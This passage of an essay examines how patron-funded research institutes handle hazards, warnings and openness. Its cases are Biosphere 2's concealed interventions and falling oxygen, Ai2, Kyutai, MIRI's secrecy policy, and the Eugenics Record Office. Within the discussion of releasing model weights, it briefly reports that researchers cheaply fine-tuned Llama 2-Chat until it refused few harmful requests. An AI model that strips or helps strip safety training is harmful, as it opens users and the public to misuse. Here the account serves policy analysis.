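Patrons sometimes take more care than companies do. A company has little reason to fund safety research that its competitors can use for free and customers won't pay for. A patron can fund such work because he does not need to sell it. In 1957 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. One of the organisers was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who, according to Bostrom and his colleagues, helped to start Britain's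 atomic bomb project and then left the American one. Bostrom and Sandberg's own research also benefited from a patron, since they worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which began in 2005 as part of a school founded with money from the computer entrepreneur James Martin.

Private money also helped expose the St Kitts trial. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which gives away a hedge-fund fortune, paid for part of KFF Health News's reporting on drug development.

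In AI, Open Philanthropy paid for safety research before most companies spent much on it. The logic of the unilateralist's curse benefits the public here, because one patron is enough to fund a study of a danger that everyone else has overlooked, and an unnecessary study usually does little harm. But safety research can depend on a single patron as much as any other research, as the Future Fund's grantees found when FTX collapsed.

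A patron who pays for other people's safety research may not be careful in his own laboratory. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, for research on keeping AI beneficial. That December he helped to found OpenAI, whose purpose was to build the technology he was worried about. Both decisions may have been sincere, and some people argue that a laboratory with no investors to satisfy, like the original OpenAI, is safer than a commercial one. But a grant to a charity requires only money from a patron, while caution in his own institute may mean giving up the result he founded it to get. A better sign of his attitude to hazard is therefore whether he has ever delayed or cancelled an experiment there because it might hurt someone.

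## Whether bad news reaches the patron

A patron can cancel a dangerous experiment only if somebody tells him it is dangerous. The people who notice a danger first are usually technicians and junior scientists, and in a founder-funded institute he pays their salaries. An institute can set up the confidential, independent reporting that Reason recommended, but the patron can still stop funding the office that runs it.

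### Self-censorship and filtering

Suppose a technician in a virus laboratory notices that an air filter is wearing out faster than it should, and thinks there is perhaps a one in twenty chance that this matters. If she reports it and it turns out to be harmless, she has held up the founder's favourite project and may look disloyal. If she keeps quiet and the problem is real, the harm will probably fall on somebody else, months later, and nobody will know what she saw. She can keep quiet without lying by deciding to wait for another month's readings.

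This is self-censorship, and it is more tempting when other jobs are scarce. The fear behind it can be reasonable. Lowell, for example, dismissed Douglass over a confidential letter. Senior people censor themselves too. In 2017, two of OpenAI's co-founders admitted that they had kept important concerns from Musk because they were afraid of losing him.

Even when people send warnings, managers may soften them or hold them back. A director who needs the patron's confidence may describe a worn filter as routine maintenance and a failed test as a delay, and may honestly expect to fix both before the patron's next visit. Small changes like these add up. If a warning has to pass through three managers, and each passes it on intact seven times in ten, it reaches the patron intact about 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). If a safety officer also speaks to the patron directly and delivers half of all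 warnings, whatever the managers do, the patron hears about 67 per cent of them. The gain shrinks if the safety officer owes her job to the same managers, because she will tend to hold back the same warnings that they do.

A founder who walks around the laboratory may hear from staff about a problem that a government department would learn of from an audit two years later, and he can act the same afternoon. Whether staff tell him depends on how he has treated people who brought him bad news before.

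### Research on speaking up

Employees often keep concerns from their bosses even in workplaces without a patron. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees, and 34 remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. In *Upward Communication in Industrial Hierarchies*, Read (1962) studied 52 pairs of managers and their immediate superiors at three companies, measuring how far each pair agreed about which problems gave the junior manager most difficulty. The junior managers who most wanted promotion had the worst-informed superiors, especially when they did not trust those superiors.

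*An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (Hofling et al., 1966) tested deference in hospitals. An unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 nurses on duty and ordered a dose of an unfamiliar drug that was twice the maximum printed on the box. Twenty-one set off to give it before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the same situation to 12 other nurses, 10 said they would have refused. People evidently overrate their own willingness to object, so a patron learns little by asking his staff whether they would speak up.

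Rank and Jacobson (1977) repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew and colleagues they could consult, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. Both experiments are small, but the difference between their results is encouraging, because an institute can arrange for staff to understand the hazards and talk to each other about them.

A leader's sense of power can also make a team less open. In *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013) prompted some team leaders to feel powerful before a group task. These leaders talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse, but only when the leader held a formal position. The effect therefore came partly from other members deferring to that position.

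The number of reported problems can mislead a patron about safety. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) compared eight hospital units whose rates of detected drug errors differed about tenfold. The units with better-regarded nurse managers had higher rates, and she concluded that their nurses felt more able to admit errors. Eight units are too few to settle the matter, and none of these studies involved an employer who was also the only source of money. The pressure to stay quiet is probably greater in an institute with one funder and an unusual subject, because nurses can usually find work at another hospital.

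### Biosphere 2

Biosphere 2 was a sealed 3.15-acre greenhouse near Oracle, Arizona, with a small ocean, a rainforest, a savannah, a desert and a farm inside. Its builders chose the name because they counted the Earth as the first biosphere. Edward Bass, the heir to a Texas oil fortune, paid about $150 million for it.

The idea came from John Allen, who led a commune called Synergia Ranch in New Mexico. Bass first visited in 1974, when he was twenty-eight, and later ran projects around the world with Allen's circle. According to *Biosphere and Loathing* (Seabrook, 1992), a magazine profile of Bass, the officers of their company, Space Biospheres Ventures, had professional training mostly in acting. Margret Augustine, the project's day-to-day manager, had never been to college. Allen told a reporter in 1985 that his patron was a problem because "he's deferred to all his life", which Allen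 called very dangerous, and that he had therefore yelled at him.

On 26 September 1991, four men and four women entered Biosphere 2 for two years, where they were supposed to grow their own food and recycle their air and water. Scientists had advised the company to leave the building empty of people for the first year, according to the environmental writer Donella Meadows (1993), but its publicity depended on the crew. Publicity also brought in visitors, who paid $9.95 each to walk round the outside.

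The company had installed a scrubber, a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air, shortly before the doors closed. It did not announce this, although it had said that the plants and animals would deal with the gas naturally. Rocky Stewart, the senior software engineer, left the day after the closure. He wrote in his resignation letter that the problem was "being swept under the CO2 scrubber rather than solved". The Los Angeles Times reported the letter four months into the mission, in *Charges of Deception, Commercialism Fill the Air at Biosphere* (1992).

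On 9 October a crew member, Jane Poynter, cut off a fingertip in a threshing machine. She left for surgery two days later and returned within hours, carrying a duffel bag. The company disclosed the bag on 4 January. It said the bag held plastic bags, two reference books, maps, film, hydrochloric acid and computer parts, and denied a critic's claim that it also held spare tamper seals for the doors. In the same statement it revealed that the crew had gone in with three months' food. The company had also pumped in 600,000 cubic feet of outside air on 9 December to replace air that had leaked out, and admitted this ten days later. Zimmer (2019) reports in the New York Times that the managers had supplied the duffel bag and that staff later made deliveries twice a month, including seeds, vitamins and mouse traps.

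The damage came from keeping these items secret. None of them was dangerous, and a scientist could have defended each one. Employees had to sign statements promising not to talk to reporters, sue the company, or admit that the statements existed. Stewart said the company's lawyers had threatened to sue him. The company did sue Louis Hawthorne, a filmmaker who had turned against the project, though it had a real grievance. He had taken $123,000 in cash and equipment to make an educational film, looked for a camera he could hide in his belt buckle, and refused to hand over his footage.

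Carl Hodges, who directed an environmental laboratory at the University of Arizona and was a key consultant to the project, went directly to Bass, its patron, and urged him to "do everything possible" to save its credibility. By late January 1992 the project had apparently cut its ties with Hodges, at least for a time.

### The missing oxygen

Over sixteen months, the oxygen in Biosphere 2's air fell from about 21 per cent, the same as outside, to about 14 per cent, until the crew were breathing as if at 14,000 feet. They had headaches, slept badly and had no energy. Rosen (2015), in *Benchmarks*, reports that Roy Walford, the crew's doctor, eventually could not complete a simple mathematical task, and that the managers decided in January 1993 to pump in oxygen. Zimmer describes the crew racing around in joy as the gas sprayed in.

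Nobody inside understood the cause of the oxygen loss at the time. In *Biosphere 2 Oxygen and other Questions*, a message posted from inside to an online discussion group, Taber MacCallum (1993) wrote that about 12,000 kilograms of oxygen had gone missing. He calculated that the carbon dioxide removed by the scrubber, which he had designed, could explain only a fifth of the loss. He also wrote that the scrubber could remove 100 to 200 parts per million of carbon dioxide a day, while a single dull day could add 300 to 400. His post shows that by then at least one crew member was discussing the scrubber and the oxygen loss in public.

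The oxygen loss began in the soil. The builders wanted quick harvests, so they had mixed in enough compost and peat to make the farm's soil about 30 per cent organic matter, compared with about 4 per cent in ordinary soil. Microbes consumed this material, using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally take in the carbon dioxide and release oxygen, but the glass blocked more than half the sunlight, so they could not keep up. Bare concrete then absorbed much of the carbon dioxide and turned it into calcium carbonate, which locked the oxygen away. Wally Broecker and Jeff Severinghaus, two geochemists from Columbia University, tested this idea by drilling into the concrete, and found that the reaction had gone much deeper inside the dome than outside.

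Instruments recorded the decline in oxygen, so the managers had data on this hazard. But they acted only when it had impaired the doctor whose judgement everyone else relied on. A safer plan would have set a minimum oxygen level in advance, so that nobody had to ask for relief while they were short of breath and the company was trying to prove its critics wrong.

### The outside scientists

The company appointed a panel of outside scientists after the early disclosures damaged its credibility. Seabrook says Bass himself asked for the panel. It had eight members in mid-1992 and later eleven, and Thomas Lovejoy, a biologist at the Smithsonian Institution, chaired it. The panel was less independent than it looked, because one member had designed the rainforest and others had dealt with the managers before.

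Seabrook watched some of its members meet the managers over dinner one evening when Bass was in the same building. Donald Spoon, a Georgetown biologist, said he was shocked by how thin the crew looked and worried that someone might black out while diving in the ocean. One man had gone from 208 pounds to 156. In a small example of filtering bad news, Marie Harding, the company's finance officer, replied that the crew was on a low-calorie diet and that Spoon was describing a worst case.

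In a report ten months into the mission, the panel criticised the project's vague goals and the crew's lack of scientific training, and called for more rigorous research. On 5 February 1993 six of the eleven members voted to dissolve the panel. The Deseret News reported three explanations. Bass blamed personality conflicts with the management team. Lovejoy said he was frustrated by the lack of progress and eager to return to other work, and would not elaborate. Eugene Odum, a leading ecologist on the panel, said most members thought the programme was very successful, and called the trouble "a failure of human relationships".

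Bass and Odum therefore agreed that people had fallen out, while Lovejoy spoke only of results. Later accounts support a more serious complaint. The Bangor Daily News' *Project's pitfalls* reported that members said the directors had kept them ignorant of many key decisions. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Rethinking the Biosphere* reported their view that calls for better science had mostly been ignored. It also cited Jack Corliss, whom the company hired as research director the month after the vote, as admitting that the project's enthusiasts had been listened to more than its doubters. If that is accurate, describing the dispute as a personality conflict made it easier for Bass to treat a warning about his managers as a quarrel between two sets of strong characters.

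### April 1994

Steve Bannon, an investment banker who later advised Donald Trump, came in during 1993 because the project was losing money. He expected a deficit of $16 million to $20 million that year. He proposed removing the top managers, the company refused, and he resigned.

A new crew of seven entered Biosphere 2 on 6 March 1994. On 1 April Bass carried out Bannon's plan after all. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Creator of Biosphere 2 Quits Project*, he had obtained a federal court order that dissolved the partnership and put the project in receivership, saying he wanted sounder management. Bannon returned as acting chief executive.

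Abigail Alling and Mark Van Thillo, members of the first crew, were safety consultants to the project and were in Japan on business. They flew back, and before dawn on 4 April they opened five of the doors, let in outside air and broke some panes of glass in the ventilation system. They said they feared for the second crew. Alling compared the situation to the management failures behind the Challenger space shuttle explosion. Police arrested them, and the company fired them. The second crew carried on until September, when the new managers ended the mission early to reassess the building's scientific uses.

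It is hard to say how much danger the second crew was in. Alling and Van Thillo knew the building's air better than the bankers did, but they had worked closely with the managers whom Bass had just removed, so loyalty to those managers and fear for the crew would both have led them to act as they did. The Tucson Citizen's *Note* (1996) describes a civil trial two years later, at which Bannon, the new chief executive, admitted that he had threatened to ram Alling's five-page statement on safety problems down her throat. He testified that her Challenger remark had humiliated him. Alling and Van Thillo won a judgment for abuse of process over the attempt to prosecute them.

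### The participants' defence

Bill Dempster, Biosphere 2's director of systems engineering, thinks most journalists misunderstood the project's purpose. *Biosphere 2 Was Science, Not a Stunt* (Dempster 2017) argues that the aim was to start a century of research on how sealed worlds behave, recording every intervention needed to keep them stable, and never to prove that such a world could look after itself. On this view, scrubbing the air and adding oxygen were measurements as much as rescues, and keeping Poynter from a surgeon to protect the seal would have been the real stunt. Dempster quotes the ecologist Howard Odum, Eugene's brother, who judged the managers' use of data and corrective action to be "in the best scientific tradition".

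Much of this is right. The crew published dozens of papers, stayed broadly healthy and helped to uncover an effect that nobody had predicted. Without the tight seal, fresh air would have hidden the oxygen loss. But the argument defends the interventions and does little to explain why the company kept quiet about them. Dempster calls accusations of secrecy entirely false, yet the company waited nearly three months to disclose the duffel bag. The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *Earth to Biosphere, Over*, written as the first crew came out, accepted cutting corners for the sake of survival but criticised the organisers for hiding it and for presenting the project as pure science.

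### Reporting, justice and learning at Biosphere 2

By Reason's standards, the project measured well but reported poorly. Dempster says that 1,000 sensors took readings every fifteen minutes. But people's reports, like every other communication, had to pass through headquarters, which in Meadows's judgement preferred "image over truth".

Its record on treating people fairly was worse. By her own account, Poynter told the project's publicity director in November 1992 that the crew had started eating seed stocks grown outside. Augustine dismissed her and ordered her out. Poynter stayed, having worked out that nobody could enforce the order without ending the mission, a protection that an employee in an ordinary building would not have had.

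Expert advice did sometimes outweigh rank in the project. Walford's medical opinion sent Poynter to hospital, and his own condition and advice eventually led the project to add oxygen. The project also learned from the first mission, giving the second crew shorter stays, visiting scientists and permission to add oxygen as needed. However, Meadows reported that the company was reluctant to follow its scientists' advice to replace the soil, because replanting would delay the next mission.

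Bass does not seem to have caused the concealment. Nothing in these accounts shows him ordering it, and he said in 1992 that the managers had handled the press "just terribly". Augustine and her colleagues decided what to announce, whom to threaten and whom to ignore. They were hiding things mainly from the public, whose admission money and admiration they wanted. Augustine told Seabrook that the allegations of fraud made no sense because all the money was Bass's. But the eight people living inside also had an interest in the truth.

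Bass chose the managers and was slow to replace them. They were old friends, and in the same 1992 interview he said he had complete confidence in them. Bad news reached him through the newspapers, Hodges and the panel, but he interpreted it first as trouble with the press and then as a clash of personalities. Some of the delay was not his fault. Dempster says that the managers' company was an equal partner and that they were never Bass's employees, which would explain why he needed a court to remove them.

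When the patron finally acted, fourteen months after the panel broke up, his reasons reportedly included cost overruns as well as scientific standards (*The Christian Science Monitor*, "Arizona's Biosphere Tries to Move From Theme Park to Science Lab"). A banker from outside the old circle had pressed the case, which is some evidence that a patron listens better to people who are not his friends, at least about money. The change did not improve the reporting of hazards, since the banker he put in charge had threatened Alling over her safety statement.

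## Openness about results and about failures

University scientists publish partly because they have to. Tenure committees read their papers, and agencies look at what the last grant produced before awarding another. Companies publish less, mostly when a paper helps them hire people or sell something. A founder-funded institute may have no tenure committee, no grant to renew and no customers. It can share everything it finds or nothing, and survive either way as long as the patron pays. How open it is depends on what the patron wants, or on what the staff think the patron wants.

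Staff ambitions slightly limit how much an institute can withhold. Researchers who may need another job need work they can show an employer, so an institute that publishes nothing will struggle to hire people early in their careers. That pressure was weak at Flagstaff, where Lowell's assistants stayed for decades and published little.

Patrons usually want results published, because discoveries bring them credit. They have much less reason to let outsiders see an accident, a near miss or a dispute over safety. An institute can share its results freely and still be closed to inspection, as Biosphere 2 was. A long list of publications is therefore poor evidence that an institute would disclose an accident.

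### When private money replaces public money

The best evidence that the source of money affects openness comes from American universities. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues studied what researchers produced after federal funding for their subject suddenly fell. They matched everyone paid by a research grant at 22 universities from 2001 to 2017 with patents, biomedical publications and tax records of their jobs.

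The best scientists may find federal grants easier to win, so a simple comparison of publicly and privately funded scientists would be misleading. The economists instead looked at 61 federal programmes whose budgets fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered. Usually an agency had raised spending on something else and cut these programmes more or less arbitrarily to pay for it. The economists compared about 1,300 people who had relied on one of these programmes for most of their funding with 16,700 people whose programmes had no such fall.

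| Outcome for the affected researchers | Change after the cut |
|---|---|
| Federal funding | 28% lower |
| Total funding | 14% lower |
| Private funding, in fields that usually attract some | 29% higher |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | about 80% lower |
| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | about twice as high |
| Number of publications | about 15% lower |

Later inventors cited the extra patents less than usual, and the missing papers were mostly the better ones, meaning basic research, well-cited work and articles in leading journals. The fall in the total number of papers is the least certain result. It is no longer statistically significant when the economists account for a cut affecting everyone in a department or programme together, though the fall in basic and well-cited papers remains significant.

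Babina and her colleagues think the main reason is who owns the results. Federal grants generally leave scientists free to publish their findings or start a company based on them. Firms negotiate contracts, and under one with New York University's medical school, the company owned all the results and treated information about them as confidential. The firm that had funded the researcher owned about 40 per cent of the patents held by companies, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

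Company money does not always stop researchers from publishing, though. *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported that researchers with industry contracts were about as free to publish as those with federal grants. The shift in funding was also small, with private money's share of the affected researchers' funding rising by only about 3 percentage points. That share averaged 13 per cent across everyone in the study. Some of the missing papers probably went unwritten because there was less money to do the work.

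We can learn little about philanthropists from the study. Its tables include non-profit organisations among private funders, but its explanation is based on contracts and patents involving companies, and the 2020 version has categories for governments, universities and private firms but none for charities. That is a large gap, because philanthropy pays for about a fifth of the research at American universities and non-profits. A patron who wants nothing back for his money has no reason to claim patents, though he has more reason if he also owns a company that could use the results.

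### The Allen Institute for AI

Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who also set up the brain institute, founded the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) in Seattle in 2014. It is a charity created "to drive high-impact AI research and engineering" (AI2, 2023). Its best-known product is OLMo, a family of language models first released in 2024.

Many developers who call a model open publish its weights and perhaps a paper, as DeepSeek does. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also publishes OLMo's training text, its training and testing code, and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Outsiders can use these materials, but not the weights alone, to check whether a test question was in the training text or to find roughly when in training the model developed an unwanted behavior.

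Few businesses would do this, since it helps their competitors. Ai2 could because its money came from Allen, first through his company Vulcan and then, after he died in 2018, through his estate. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up on Allen's instructions. The fund launched publicly in August 2025 and also supports bioscience and environmental work. Allen's sister Jody sits on Ai2's board.

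Ai2's founder is dead, and the large endowment that supports the institute belongs to the fund, so Ai2 is less secure than it would be if it held the money itself. In March 2026 the Seattle technology news site GeekWire reported that the fund would stop giving Ai2 an overall sum each year and would ask for proposals instead. Unnamed people with knowledge of the matter told the site that the fund was likely to favour practical applications of AI over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that the fund was still developing its strategy.

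Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, announced his departure on 12 March. Microsoft then hired him for its Superintelligence team, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two leading researchers, one of whom, Hanna Hajishirzi, had co-led OLMo. Ai2's chair, Bill Hilf, said Farhadi wanted to work at the extreme frontier of AI, and that the board had to consider whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep up with the technology companies. His concern was reasonable, because if the fund spent 5 per cent of its capital a year, it would have about $155 million across all its subjects, while companies spend billions on their most advanced models.

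Ai2 has some protection. GeekWire reported that all its programmes for 2026 had funding in place. The National Science Foundation and the chip-maker Nvidia are also backing a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for science, which is about $30 million a year that does not depend on the fund. But Hajishirzi was one of the project's lead investigators, and Nvidia has its own interest in open models because people need chips to run them.

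Ai2's openness can shrink even if nobody at the fund objects to publishing, because the fund may prefer subjects that produce fewer models to publish. The episode also shows the difference between the two kinds of openness. Anyone could download the text that OLMo had trained on, but the public learned from unnamed sources in a news report why Ai2's funding was changing.

### Kyutai

Kyutai, a laboratory in Paris, has three living patrons: Xavier Niel, who founded the French telecoms company Free; Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping company CMA CGM; and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Cyber Valley's *Launch of Europe's independent AI research lab* describes Kyutai, which opened on 17 November 2023, as a non-profit "entirely dedicated to open research". The patrons promised €300 million by 2027. Kyutai says its mission is to build AGI and "democratize" it through open science.

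The laboratory grew from six people to 22, including interns, by June 2026. Its best-known release is Moshi, a speech system that can listen while it talks, so users can interrupt it. Kyutai has also released Mimi, which compresses speech so that a model can process it, and Helium 1, a small language model, with the tools to rebuild its training data. In Journal du Net's *Kyutai créera plusieurs world models selon les cas d'usage* (2026), co-founder Alexandre Défossez said that Nvidia had built a product on Moshi and that the developers of Qwen in China and Mistral in France had reused Kyutai's speech technology. He also said that, as far as he knew, Kyutai was the only leading research laboratory that was entirely open.

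Ai2 could dispute that. Kyutai has also made at least one exception. In 2025 it released a text-to-speech model without the component that copies a voice from a recording, because people could have used it to imitate someone without permission.

In December 2025 a group of Kyutai researchers launched Gradium, which sells voice AI. Bloomberg's *Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel Back French AI Voice Startup Gradium* (2025) reported that it had raised $70 million from investors including all three of Kyutai's patrons. Gradium had worked in secret for three months before the launch, according to Science|Business, and its chief executive, Neil Zeghidour, said it planned to be much better than every other voice product by the end of 2026. Kyutai's promise of openness covers its own research and does not oblige Gradium to publish.

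Paquette (2026), in *Kyutai, le labo IA à but non lucratif*, revealed that Kyutai had quietly opened a subsidiary, Kyutai Transfer, over the summer to sell consulting, training and technical help. The subsidiary can also buy stakes in other companies. Paquette was writing for l'Informé, a news site in which Niel is a shareholder. A spokeswoman compared the subsidiary to the commercial arms of the Institut Curie, a French cancer-research centre, and the Linux Foundation, but Paquette pointed out that billionaires had not created or supported either institution. The spokeswoman also said that Kyutai would keep publishing all of its work, including work for partners. Musset (2026), in *Kyutai, le laboratoire d’IA de Xavier Niel, se lance dans le commercial*, thought the change inevitably recalled OpenAI, which had also started out promising openness, but Kyutai says the two are not comparable.

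The evidence so far suggests that Kyutai is keeping its commitment to open science. It remains a non-profit and still releases models, whereas OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into its for-profit company. Kyutai is also providing the initial funding for KE:SAI, a self-driving and robotics laboratory that, according to the Tübingen AI Center, will share that commitment.

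However, Kyutai's patrons now own shares in a company that benefits from the laboratory's methods and former staff. CMA CGM uses Kyutai's technology to read out articles from the newspaper La Provence, and Kyutai works with Scaleway, a company in Niel's group, on access to computing power. These conflicts of interest are small, and open release reduces them because competitors can use the same models. Kyutai's openness will face a harder test when the €300 million runs out. The patrons could renew the funding, or they could expect Kyutai to support itself with what Transfer earns. If it depends on contracts, some clients will want to keep the results to themselves, as the sponsors in Babina's study did.

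### Research kept private on purpose

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, became less open about its results. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and it was later one of the first organisations to study how to keep very capable AI under control. MIRI published its mathematical work freely for years, but in November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most new research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results inside the institute unless they decided that releasing a particular one would do some good.

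Soares's main concern was that publishing could be dangerous. MIRI wanted to understand how intelligent systems work well enough to make them safe, but that understanding could also help somebody build a dangerous one sooner. Once MIRI published a result, it could not take it back, whereas it could always publish later. Soares also wanted his researchers to think freely. If they expected to publish everything, they might avoid important ideas that looked risky to share. Finally, he preferred to spend time on research rather than on writing papers for outsiders.

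MIRI did not depend on a single patron. Peter Thiel was an important early donor, and later ones included Open Philanthropy and several people with cryptocurrency fortunes, among them Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Donors kept giving despite MIRI's secrecy. In 2020 Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange, together gave $7.7 million over two years, the largest grant that Open Philanthropy had arranged for MIRI. Private donors could fund research that the public could not read as long as they trusted the people doing it, but a public agency would have found such spending hard to defend.

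Critics replied that outsiders could now only take MIRI's work on trust. Other researchers could not find mistakes in work they never saw, and people who compared charities for donors complained that they could no longer judge MIRI's. Outsiders cannot tell an institute with brilliant secret results from one with none. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, when the institute was already becoming more private, wrote in 2021 that it had also told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. If her account is right, the policy deprived MIRI of some of the internal criticism that might have replaced outside review.

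In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017, the main reason for its policy of keeping research private, had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in the programme to prioritise it. They later moved the institute towards public argument and policy work, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers calling for a halt to the development of superhuman AI. MIRI has never published most of its private research.

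Outsiders cannot tell whether MIRI's secrecy kept anything dangerous out of the wrong hands, or whether open criticism would have exposed the programme's problems in one year instead of three. MIRI deserves credit for publicly admitting the failure when no outsider could have discovered it. It kept its results secret but disclosed that they were disappointing, which is roughly the reverse of what Biosphere 2's managers did. But a general admission of failure is of limited use to other scientists, who need to know which approaches failed and why to avoid repeating them.

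### Releasing model weights

MIRI was worried about releasing ideas, but the larger dispute now is about releasing model weights. Weights are more dangerous to release in one respect, because anyone who downloads them already has the system and doesn't have to build it from a paper.

Open weights are valuable to science, including safety research. A researcher who can use a model only through a company's website sees little besides its answers. With the weights, she can examine its internal calculations, retrain it to see which behaviours persist, and repeat an experiment years after the company has withdrawn the model. She also does not need the developer's permission, which matters most if her findings embarrass the developer. Small firms and poorer countries can build on the model without paying for it or fear of losing access. Supporters add that if only a few companies control the most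 capable systems, their power is itself a danger.

The objection to releasing a model's weights is that release is permanent and removes the developer's control. A company that offers its model through a website can block a user who is planning an attack, or quickly fix a weakness. Once the weights are public, it can do neither. Safety training does not solve this, because users can undo it. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues retrained the largest version of Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta, for less than $200, after which it refused very few harmful requests. The model was weak enough that the consequences were limited, but they could be much worse if someone did the same to a model that could help design a pathogen.

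Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open weights should measure marginal risk, the harm that open weights add beyond what people could already do with search engines and closed models. They found that most studies of misuse had not done this. In July of that year, the US Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open-weight models for dangers but not to restrict them yet. Both judgements were reasonable for the models of the time, but they have to be made again for each more capable generation, because the marginal risk can be close to zero for one model and large for the next.

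The marginal risk of releasing a model also depends on what other laboratories have released. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, publishing another adds little danger. The first release at a new level of ability matters most, and the unilateralist's curse applies fully to it because nobody can reverse the decision. Even when a rival is close behind and will publish a similar model in four months, waiting is useful because it gives software companies that time to repair the weaknesses such a model could find.

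Companies that sell access to their models have a commercial reason to keep the weights secret, and that secrecy also limits the danger. A laboratory funded by gifts lacks that reason, so a patron who believes in openness can release a dangerous model without losing a customer. He can also withhold one without losing revenue, which a company may find harder. The decision depends on his judgement, and he may have publicly promised openness years before anyone knew what the models would be able to do.

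A laboratory can keep most of the benefit of openness without releasing everything at once. It can publish its methods and test results, give outside researchers supervised access to the weights, and release the weights publicly once those researchers have looked for dangerous abilities. Kyutai did something simpler when it published a speech model without the part that copies voices. The weakness of supervised access is that the laboratory chooses who gets it and can leave out its critics. Full release is therefore better for models that can do little harm, which probably include most of those from Ai2 and Kyutai. For the first model at a dangerous new level of ability, the laboratory should delay release. Before it starts training, while there is no finished model to show the patron, it should write down which abilities would cause a delay.

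## Who can call the institute to account

A laboratory can commit in writing to delay a release if it finds certain dangers, then change its mind when the delay becomes inconvenient. In the United States, several groups could hold a founder-funded institute to such a commitment, but their powers differ greatly.

| Who | What they can ask for | What they can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees or directors | Any document or explanation | Dismissal of the director, an end to a project |
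| Tax authorities | Accounts, names of large donors, payments to insiders | Extra taxes, loss of tax exemption |
| State attorney general, through the courts | Evidence that a charity serves its stated purpose | New trustees, repayment of money |
| Safety and product regulators | Licences, inspections, accident reports | Fines, closure, sometimes prosecution |
| Scientific reviewers | Data and methods | Rejection of a paper, a critical report |
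| Staff | Answers from their managers | Resignation, disclosure, a lawsuit over unfair dismissal |
| Journalists | Nothing by right | Bad publicity |

Staff and scientific reviewers are the most likely to understand a hazard, but they need others to act on it. Trustees could act the same day, but the patron has often chosen them and may be one himself. Government officials don't depend on the patron, but they can enforce only the rules that a legislature has written. An institute set up as a company owned by its patron answers to even fewer people, because an attorney general's duty to protect charitable purposes does not extend to it.

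### The Eugenics Record Office

Eugenics was a movement to change human heredity by encouraging some people to have children and stopping others. In 1910 the biologist Charles Davenport was running a research station at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, for the Carnegie Institution of Washington (now Carnegie Science). That year he persuaded Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, to pay for an office to study and apply eugenics. According to the office's own history, in the DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, she established and supported the office, worked out its policy, and then gave it to the Carnegie Institution with an endowment of $500,000. The transfer took effect in January 1918.

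The office trained 258 field workers between 1910 and 1924, according to *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)*. Many of them went to asylums, orphanages and poorhouses to record traits they believed were hereditary. Some of their notes were gossip. In *Eugenics and Modern Biology*, the historian Garland Allen (2011) quotes one field worker who described a man she had never met, who had died almost fifty years earlier, as "a peculiar, silly old fellow". Davenport and his colleagues turned such notes into family trees and concluded that single genes caused complicated behaviour. In 1919 he argued that a love of the sea was inherited in the families of naval officers.

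Harry Laughlin, the office's superintendent, took this work to legislators as eugenics expert to the House immigration committee. He testified that southern and eastern Europeans were overrepresented in prisons. But he compared prisoners counted in 1921 with the population in the 1910 census, taken before many of the immigrants had arrived. Allen says in *Flaws in Eugenics Research* that these and similar figures supplied the "scientific" basis for the 1924 law that severely restricted immigration from those regions.

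Laughlin also wrote a model law for compulsory sterilisation, and more than thirty states adopted versions of it. In 1927 his written evidence supported Virginia's case for sterilising Carrie Buck, a young woman he had never met, and the Supreme Court ruled for the state. By the 1960s, American states had sterilised more than 60,000 people without their consent, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *Eugenics Record Office Collection*. Germany's 1933 sterilisation law, which drew partly on Laughlin's model, led to more than 400,000 sterilisations. Laughlin gave such laws the backing of a respected scientific institution, but he did not cause all of this, since Indiana had passed a sterilisation law in 1907, before the office existed.

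Twenty-two years before the review that condemned the office, David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London had criticized the work of American researchers, including Davenport. Heron, himself a committed eugenicist, wrote in 1913 that they had collected data with a bias towards one theory and presented it with "extraordinary carelessness".

The delay happened mainly because the people best placed to object mostly approved. *To the Rescue* (1915), an admiring notice of Harriman's gift, lists a supervising board that included Alexander Graham Bell and William Welch, who also led the Rockefeller Institute's scientific board. Davenport's board protected nobody from him, because its members shared his assumptions or did not press their doubts. Most scientists respected the office until the late 1930s.

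Those who disagreed often did so privately. Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist, resigned in 1915 from a breeders' committee that he thought was claiming more than it could justify, but he gave his reasons only in a letter to Davenport. Allen argues that because scientists kept their doubts to letters and academic journals, the public assumed that geneticists as a group endorsed eugenics. Morgan published his main criticisms in 1925 and 1932, after the immigration law had passed and when most of the damage to its targets was hard to undo.

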